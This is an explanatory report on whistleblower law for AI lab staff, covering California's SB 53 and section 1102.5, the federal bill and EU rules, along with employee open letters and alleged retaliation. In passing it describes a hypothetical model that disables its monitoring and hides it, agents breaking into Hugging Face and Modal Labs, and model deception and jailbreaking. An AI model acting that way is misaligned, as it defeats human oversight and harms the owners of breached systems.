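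The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has passed laws for particular industries, such as nuclear energy in 1978 and later the airlines, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recounts. It has not passed one for AI, so an AI researcher relies mainly on state law. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate public policy, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether this rule will help in a particular case. Otherwise, most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason.

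### Five questions

Whether an employee has protection depends on five questions:

1. Who is she? Some laws cover every employee, while others cover only certain jobs or also include contractors.
2. What is she reporting? Most laws cover violations of the law, and only some cover dangers that are legal.
3. Whom does she tell? The usual choices are a government agency or somebody inside the company who can act.
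4. What does she believe? She normally needs reasonable grounds for her report, but she doesn't have to be right.
5. What can she get if the company punishes her anyway?

The fifth question matters only if an employee has a good answer to each of the first four. For example, a safety researcher with proof of a crime may get no protection if she takes it to a newspaper.

### California's general law

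Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. Under FindLaw's text of the section, an employee may report a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the violation happened. Her employer also can't punish her for refusing to break the law or for reporting a previous employer. The protection for reporting a previous employer is useful in the AI industry, where people move between a handful of labs.

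If the company retaliates, the employee can sue for damages, and the court can make the company pay her lawyers. The company also owes her a penalty of up to $10,000. At Anthropic, where the average employee costs more than $100,000 a month in pay and stock, that is about three days of one person's compensation. Damages and bad publicity therefore deter retaliation much more than the penalty does.

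The biggest gap is that section 1102.5 protects only reports of violations of the law. LawAI imagines a lab whose tests show that its model gives extremely effective help with a biological weapon after a little "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). If the lab releases the model anyway and no law forbids it, section 1102.5 doesn't protect a tester who warns the state. The section also has an exception for trade secrets, so an employer can still discipline someone who reveals one.

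### What SB 53 added

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It gives AI companies new duties, so employees have more violations to report under section 1102.5. It also protects some employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains developers' new duties. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Any employee who reasonably believes that their lab has published a misleading account of its safety work can now tell the state attorney general.

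The law protects only a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could mean only a few members of the safety team, or a large share of a lab's staff, since anyone in information security helps prevent the theft of models. A capabilities researcher might be the first to notice alarming behaviour during training, but she can't be sure the law covers her.

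The danger must also be very large. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
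- escape the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2*.

These limits exclude some serious dangers. Suppose a covered employee thinks a model could help criminals shut down hospitals, killing 200 people. If the criminals direct the attack, the risk falls outside the definition however many people die. If the model acts alone but harms 40 people in each of five separate attacks, the risk may still fall outside it, because no single incident harms more than 50.

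SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy complained to San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause, but that criticism is too harsh because the law requires only reasonable cause. The same article's comparison of whistleblower laws wrongly lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. A frightened engineer could probably misread the law too, since journalists who studied it did.

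SB 53 also gives covered employees better protection against their own contracts. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not make a contract that prevents these employees from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. Section 1102.5 mentions rules, regulations and policies but not contracts. SB 53's whistleblower section has no trade-secret exception of its own.

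A covered employee still can't safely disclose everything. Federal law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not have that immunity, so she would be wise to describe the danger without explaining how the model works.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made a report every month on the investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in the report. A covered employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the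 channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her manager identified and punished her.

### Which companies does it cover?

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

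That list is almost certainly too short now. Labs often keep the computing power behind a model secret, so a count based on public information will miss some labs. Anthropic published a plan for complying with SB 53 before the law took effect, and San Francisco Public Press had already described the company as one of the large firms subject to it. Anthropic's revenue is now many times the threshold. Google and Meta very likely trained their newest models with at least 10²⁶ operations. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so it is probably a large developer too.

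Protection also depends on where the employee works. LawAI notes that these rules govern only employment contracts under California law, so a Google DeepMind researcher in London would normally have to rely on British law even if SB 53 applies to Google.

### A public post

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco writes on X, "My employer is reckless." She reveals nothing confidential and has never signed a non-disparagement clause. Her post probably breaks no contract, but the lab can still dismiss her for it immediately.

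She is a covered employee, but recklessness isn't necessarily a violation of the law or a catastrophic risk. Neither California law lists the public among the people she may tell, so her post would have gone to the wrong audience even if she had written, and could prove, that the lab broke SB 53 by hiding an incident.

Suppose instead that she sends her evidence to the attorney general on Monday, publishes the post on Tuesday and loses her job on Wednesday. The law protects the report but not the post. If she shows that the report probably contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. It might succeed if it has dismissed other people for similar posts.

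There are good reasons to treat a public post differently from a report to an official. The official can keep the report confidential while checking it, but nobody can take back a post, and a false one may do a lot of damage. Whistleblower laws are also mainly meant to get information to someone who can investigate.

Going public can still work better than making a legally protected report. OpenAI changed its exit agreements after former employees gave documents to a journalist, even though neither of California's whistleblower laws lists journalists as protected recipients. Jacob Coxon avoided the risk of being fired by announcing his resignation from Anthropic in the same thread as his criticism.

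### A late incident report

Suppose that during ordinary work inside the lab, a model switches off the system that monitors it and hides what it has done. If this materially increases catastrophic risk, it is a critical safety incident even though nobody has been hurt. The lab discovers it on 3 March and has until 18 March to report it. On 25 March an engineer who works on the lab's billing software learns from a colleague in the compliance team that nobody has filed a report, and she tells the attorney general.

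She isn't a covered employee, but section 1102.5 still protects her because it applies to anyone who reports a violation of state law, and missing the deadline is one. Even if the compliance team had filed the report without telling her colleague, she would be protected as long as she had good reason to believe him. LawAI points out that this gives labs a reason to tell their staff about the incident reports they file.

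On 10 March, though, the lab would still have had eight days left, so there would have been no violation to report. A covered employee could have relied on SB 53 to warn the attorney general about the catastrophic risk itself, but the billing engineer could not.

This report is also the most likely of the three to lead to action. The attorney general can pursue a missed deadline, and SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million for breaking its safety rules. But LawAI doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law.

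Many alarming events would not start the deadline for reporting an incident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, no deaths or injuries came to light, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. If a model deceives its developer, that can count as an incident even without any injury, but not during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's cybersecurity test was designed to do so, and an employee would have to decide whether to speak without knowing which side would win.

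### A warning from an outside evaluator

The third person works for a non-profit that tests models before release. A lab gives her early access, and she finds that the lab's published safety report leaves out the worst results. She tells the attorney general. The lab can't dismiss her, because she doesn't work there, but it can end the non-profit's access and choose a more agreeable tester.

Neither California law clearly protects her against this. LawAI notes that SB 53 gives evaluation companies no protection, either for making reports or for helping government investigations. Section 1102.5 restrains her own employer, and its wording doesn't require the violation to be her employer's, so the non-profit probably couldn't dismiss her to please the lab. It just doesn't stop the lab from punishing the non-profit. (Temporary workers whom an agency places inside a lab may do better, because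 section 1102.5 treats some client companies as employers.)

The evaluator has less legal protection against the lab than the billing engineer, although she knows much more about the model. The researcher who called her employer reckless has even less protection. Neither California law protects her against anyone for what she did, whereas the evaluator at least made the right kind of report to the right official.

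### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), would close some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The House version is H.R.3460.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, with no 50-person threshold. They could report violations of federal law, as well as weak security that might let someone steal advanced AI. They could also report "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law.

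| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's additional rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Any employee | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What? | Violations of any law | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law, weak security, and failures to respond to danger |
| To whom? | Government agencies, or someone inside who can act | The attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone inside who can act |
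| On what belief? | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief |
| What does she get? | Damages, legal fees and up to $10,000 | Damages, legal fees and a court order against retaliation | Her job back, double back pay and damages |

An employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't force her into private arbitration first.

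The bill would therefore override a confidentiality agreement that forbade a protected report. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that this helps an employee only after she has spoken, not while she is deciding whether to speak. They prefer the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which prohibits imposing an agreement that impedes people from reporting to the agency, even if the agreement never silences anyone. One company paid $18 million under that rule, whereas California's maximum penalty for retaliating against one employee is $10,000.

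The bill's most contested words are "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete this phrase. They argue that it would require a whistleblower to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. No comparable federal law requires this, and because the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, a company could point to almost any action it had taken. They would instead protect any report of a "substantial and specific danger", a phrase that courts have interpreted for three decades in federal employees' cases.

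The problem may be slightly smaller than they suggest. The bill also protects reports of conduct that an employee "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she could be wrong about whether the company's response was adequate and still be protected. But suppose she warns her manager on Monday that a model can help make a pathogen. He promises to look into it, and the lab still plans to release the model on Friday. If she goes to Congress on Wednesday, it's unclear whether the company has failed to respond, and she shouldn't need a lawyer to find out. If the wording is meant to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, a clear deadline would do that better.

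The bill has other gaps. It doesn't protect anyone who goes to the public, even when every official channel has failed. It doesn't cover violations of state law, so it wouldn't protect the billing engineer if she reported only that her lab had missed SB 53's deadline. It would protect the outside evaluator if the lab paid her directly as a contractor, but if she worked for a separate non-profit, it wouldn't protect her against the lab. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement.

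The bill also doesn't make clear whether it protects equity. Suppose a lab illegally dismisses an engineer who earns $300,000 a year and has $900,000 of shares due to vest over the next 18 months. If she wins her case after 18 months, she has lost $450,000 in salary, and double back pay gives her $900,000. If the court also counts the shares as back pay, she gets a total of $2.7 million. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence in the bill could settle the question.

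### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law. BillTrack50 lists its last action as referral to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress was still weighing other changes to the defence bill in early December, and it is unclear whether the final version will include the whistleblower amendment. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

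The main rival to Grassley's bill is the Great American AI Act, a much broader proposal that also includes whistleblower protections. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill stronger for whistleblowers.

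The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it isn't an AI law. But if the draft suspended SB 53's duties, employees would have fewer violations to report under section 1102.5. California whistleblowers could lose protection unless the federal rules replaced what SB 53 gives them.

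In July the draft led to a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Whistleblower protection has supporters in both parties, but it competes with other AI proposals for Congress's time.

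### Securities law, labour law, New York and Europe

Some employees can use laws that have nothing to do with AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, protects people at listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. If a prospectus hid a failed safety test that mattered to investors, an employee who told the SEC might have a good claim to protection. OpenAI's staff probably won't have the same protection until their company lists.

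American labour law protects most non-managerial employees who act together over pay or working conditions. The protection sometimes covers what they say to the press. It would probably cover ten engineers who publicly object to compulsory night shifts, but probably not one researcher who says that the product could kill everyone, because she is criticising the product rather than her working conditions.

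New York's protection is broader than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. San Francisco Public Press reports that New York will rely on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI employees who reasonably believe there is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI says the whistleblower law can cover contractors, and can apply to a serious danger to even one person. A lab employee in New York could therefore be protected for reporting a danger far too small for California's SB 53.

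The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports that someone has broken the Act, with effect from August 2026. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects relatives who might suffer at work, which could matter to couples who both work in AI. (California's section 1102.5 has a similar rule for family members, but SB 53 doesn't.)

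Unlike the California laws, the directive sometimes protects people who go public. It protects an employee who has reported a breach through official channels if nobody took appropriate action in time, or one who reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. A post that only called the employer reckless would still be unlikely to be protected, because the employee has to be reporting a breach. The directive mainly helps people who work in EU countries, and most staff at the frontier labs work elsewhere.

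### False alarms and leaked secrets

Employers object to broad protection mainly because employees may be wrong or may reveal valuable secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that if the law protected too many people, the number who might use it unfairly would go "really high". He said the labs also feared that whistleblowers would draw them into public or private disputes.

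These concerns helped shape SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version, describes protection for any employee who reported a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law lowered the number to 50 but limited this protection to covered employees. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, made or accepted the narrower definition of who was covered in the last weeks before the vote, and his office declined to say who had asked for it.

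Missing a real danger is much worse than investigating false alarms, though the fear of false alarms is reasonable. If employees make 20 reports in a year, 19 of them mistaken, and each takes 200 hours to investigate, finding the real danger takes 4,000 hours, or about two people's work for a year. A company with thousands of employees can easily spare two people. A state office with few AI experts may struggle, which is a reason to hire experts and to encourage staff to report internally when they trust their managers.

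An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might also make a report to protect herself. This would be easier under Gitau and colleagues' proposal that courts presume any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. An employer with good records could still defend itself, but doing so would take effort.

The argument about secrets is weaker when the report goes to a government official in confidence. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of these reports, but Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the summary to leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. No law described here would protect an engineer who gave model weights to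 a competitor. Officials can leak or lose information, so a report should contain no more technical detail than they need.

The committee's analysis also gives the best argument for accepting some risk. Most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models without inside information, so officials may not know what to investigate if employees stay quiet.

### Alleged retaliation

Proven cases of a frontier lab punishing an employee for a safety report are hard to find, but several people say it has happened to them or to colleagues. The two sides usually disagree about why the company dismissed someone.

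Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team, in 2021 after she protested the departure of her colleague Timnit Gebru. Google said Mitchell had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of the company. She later described whistleblowing to a Senate hearing as "you and you alone against a company making a ton of money".

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He said the company later told him the memo was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI accused him of leaking information and denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. The federal bill would protect this type of warning because it covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal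 advanced AI.

OpenAI and the safety executive who opposed erotica in ChatGPT also disagree about why it dismissed her in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had raised concerns about child safety too, and argue that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

To bring a claim under section 1102.5 of California law, she would need to have had reasonable cause to believe that the product would break a child-protection law, and to have told a manager so. She would have to show that telling the manager probably contributed to her dismissal, but not that it was the only reason. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she had argued only that the product was unwise, section 1102.5 would give her no claim.

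## What do staff say while still employed?

Some employees criticise their company while still working there. In 2026, well over a thousand people at the frontier labs signed public statements about how companies should develop or sell AI, and several senior researchers warned of human extinction without leaving their jobs.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Staff at Google and OpenAI, which were also negotiating with the Pentagon, published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing both uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

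The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). When Engadget counted about 450, roughly half of the signatories were anonymous. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gives 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signatures by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at almost a thousand. Google's larger number mostly reflects its size, since 573 people are well under 1% of its staff and the 93 at OpenAI were about 2% of theirs.

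OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at almost the same time, and two of its researchers publicly criticised the deal. OpenAI said its terms ruled out both uses that the signatories opposed. But the signatories had also asked the rival companies to refuse jointly, and a separate deal made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Employees of Google and OpenAI then backed Anthropic in its legal fight with the government, signing a court filing in a personal capacity.

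At Google the dispute went on for months. According to The Decoder, more than 100 of its AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, then chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Gemini models. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that in late April hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work altogether. By early May DeepMind staff were trying to form a union over military contracts. One of them told Fortune (2026) that a union might help the leadership "grow a spine". The staff's plans included strikes in which they would stop working on products such as Gemini.

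Google's staff had won a similar fight in 2018. Thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and several resigned. Google then gave up the contract. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have since weakened their bargaining power. In 2026, a competitor was also willing to take the Pentagon's work, which made it harder for Google to refuse.

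### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and that its agents had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

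A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its only request was for the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the signatories wanted tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to pause, so someone could sign while hoping that nobody would ever use these tools. The argument for building them early is that slowing down requires cooperation between companies, and eventually between governments. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks it will be too late to arrange that cooperation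 once it is urgent.

On the first day, 1,134 people signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The largest groups came from Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

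Many signatories were very senior, including Amodei and at least four other Anthropic co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Ilya Sutskever also signed, as did some recruiters and salespeople. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned.

OpenAI also endorsed the statement as a company. OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic's leaders had signed the statement.

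The 533 Anthropic employees who signed were about 10% of its staff two months later, and a slightly larger share of its smaller workforce in July. The 330 from OpenAI were about 7% of its staff in March, and probably a smaller share by July, because it was hiring. These figures count only first-day signatures, and people can agree with a statement without signing it. But some Anthropic employees may have signed partly because their chief executive had.

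Signing also required very little of the companies. OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model a month later, which was consistent with the statement. The list is good evidence that senior people at rival labs think a slowdown may become necessary, but much weaker evidence that they would accept one that hurt their own company.

### After Coxon's warning

Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon is best known for putting the risk of extinction above 10%, but his comments on alignment reveal more about Anthropic. Hubinger believed that the company was doing what it could, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, took this to mean that Anthropic is not on a path to a solution. That is stronger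 than what Hubinger wrote, since a company that is not clearly on track may still solve the problem.

Nobody can measure the chance of extinction, so Hubinger's 10% is a personal guess, however well informed. But he leads Anthropic's research on alignment, so he is one of the people best placed to know whether the company has a plan for it. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also publicly supported part of Coxon's warning.

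Some lab staff outside Anthropic also worry about extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. But he once worked at Anthropic, and safety researchers at different labs often know one another, so their estimates are not fully independent.

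Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark of OpenAI asked whether things were moving too fast and added that he was "honestly not sure", according to Slashdot. An OpenAI engineer had sounded more certain in February, writing, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." KFGO reported that the engineer's post alluded to widespread job losses, so "existential" probably did not mean extinction.

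Pachocki, who favours voluntary slowdowns and binding rules, also said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability". Developers can often catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and he worried that competition would push companies towards models whose reasoning nobody can follow. Koch (2026) pointed out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which by the company's own account is harder to monitor. Pachocki may have thought this model was acceptable, or he may have lost the argument, but either way a chief scientist's public worry does not reliably indicate what the company will release that week.

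Other employees have disagreed with such warnings. Yann LeCun dismissed fears of extinction for years while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In September 2026 the most prominent dismissals came from outside the labs. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the worries "made up" while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. Huang has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, because it would make Nvidia's chips less valuable.

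A researcher who thinks her colleagues are exaggerating has less reason to speak publicly than they do. She doesn't think anyone's life depends on her speaking up, and she would be contradicting her own chief executive. The public statements therefore probably overstate how widely staff share these fears.

### Raising a concern inside the company

Most concerns never reach the public. An employee can speak to her manager, write a memo, ask a question at a company meeting, or go to the compliance department or the board, and most people start with one of these internal routes. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a Berlin non-profit that supports worried insiders. Its *AI Companies* cites American financial regulators, who report that about three-quarters of the whistleblowers they paid awards to had first tried to solve the problem within their company.

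Staff can work on safety concerns with their company's top leaders. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he worked with executives and the board to broker a commitment between companies to keep models' reasoning comprehensible. The commitment addresses the same danger that Pachocki described in public.

Going over a manager's head is riskier. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, was an outside tester of GPT-4 before its release. He told OpenAI's board that he thought the testing programme was too small and the company's early safety measures didn't work, and OpenAI removed him from the programme. In August 2025 he praised the company for fixing much of what had bothered him. By then, outside testers had more time and automated access, and some could read the model's reasoning. His complaint looks reasonable in hindsight, though it may not have caused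 any of these changes.

A written policy is supposed to make this less risky. It should tell an employee who will read her report, when she will get an answer, and whom to approach if her complaint is about the person in charge. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked them who receives internal reports. One company listed only human resources and outside authorities. Human resources can deal with a bullying manager, but it is less suited to handling a report that the chief executive is about to release a dangerous model. Another company listed six recipients, including the board and an independent third party.

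AIWI compared six companies in mid-2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French lab Mistral. All said they had a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI had published its policy, after the scandal over its exit agreements. None published results, such as how many reports they received or how many whistleblowers later left.

OpenAI issued a new policy in January 2026, following similar steps by Anthropic, according to The Information. The policy assigns reports to the compliance team, sets out protections for staff in particular countries and links to the California attorney general's hotline. AIWI's *Press Coverage and Media Appearances* quotes an assessment that it wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore disclosed more than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, unless those three have published policies since AIWI's comparison.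 California's SB 53 now requires every large developer to offer an anonymous internal channel, so developers now differ mostly in who investigates reports and how much staff can find out before making one.

The Information also reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. The companies seem to prefer protections they write themselves. A company can revise its own policy after a difficult case, and an employee may be unable to enforce it in court.

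The companies have a selfish reason to run these channels well. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests the channels could act as a pressure valve, since an employee who gets a serious answer internally has less reason to call a journalist.

### What insiders told AIWI

Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, described its survey of lab employees in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. AIWI sent a separate link for each company through its own network, then added a public call for responses. It collected no names. The survey was still open in August 2025, when Koch gave these early results:

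- 55% worked at a company that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know that it existed.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was dangerous.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

Koch presented these percentages without saying how many people answered, which makes them hard to use. If the 55% came from 20 people, the true figure for similar staff could easily be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. If it came from 200, the true figure would probably be between 48% and 62%.

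The survey recruited people through the network of a whistleblowing charity. They probably distrust their employers more than most staff do, so the survey may exaggerate distrust. But they should also know more about whistleblowing than their colleagues, so if most of them had never seen their company's policy, the share of all staff who haven't seen it may be even higher.

Some written answers help explain that ignorance. One person said it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures, and another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. If so, an employee could attract suspicion just by finding out how to make a report.

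AIWI has since designed a better survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. AIWI says every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. That should make people more willing to take part, but it will make the companies harder to compare. AIWI says it does not intend to rank them.

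Other staff talk to journalists anonymously while keeping their jobs. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 such cases between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all the named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade. Of the 30, 16 concerned AI safety. AIWI selected the cases, so they are not a full count. Anonymity is an understandable choice. Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers in 15 industries and found retaliation in 57–67% of cases.

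### Why labs tolerate some criticism

Two months before Anthropic listed its shares, Hubinger said publicly that the company had no plan for its most important problem. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whose public comments had been far less embarrassing.

The three were Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They replied that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made available to her, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety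 organizations".

Koch and his two co-authors treat the firings as proof that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than itself. Koch campaigns for whistleblower protection, so he is not neutral, and the public cannot see either side's evidence. Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but so had OpenAI's chief scientist, so her signature was probably not why she was dismissed. Both sides agree that the dispute was about information and contact with outsiders. Labs seem to tolerate alarming opinions more readily than unauthorised disclosures, as their confidentiality agreements would suggest.

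Criticism is also safer when it matches what the company tells governments. Anthropic has long warned about extinction and argued for enforceable rules, so Hubinger largely agreed with his employer, but in blunter language. OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" outright. The letter on military uses, by contrast, asked Google and OpenAI to turn down a customer. About half of its early signatories hid their names, compared with 24% of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day. Fear of the government could explain part of that gap, since the Pentagon was in open conflict with Anthropic at the time.

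Seniority and scarce skills also protect staff who speak out. Anthropic is unlikely to discipline Amodei for signing a petition. Hubinger would be hard to replace, other labs would want to hire him, and firing him for agreeing with Coxon would have strengthened Coxon's case. A software engineer at Google has much less protection, as the DeepMind staff who wanted a union had noticed.

Some tolerance comes from company policy, such as Anthropic's promise not to use its old non-disparagement agreements against people who raise safety concerns. Such promises matter most to people who are not famous and who disagree with their chief executive, but few public cases have tested them so far.

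Public agreement between rivals can also expose them to lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, ten days after Coxon resigned, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

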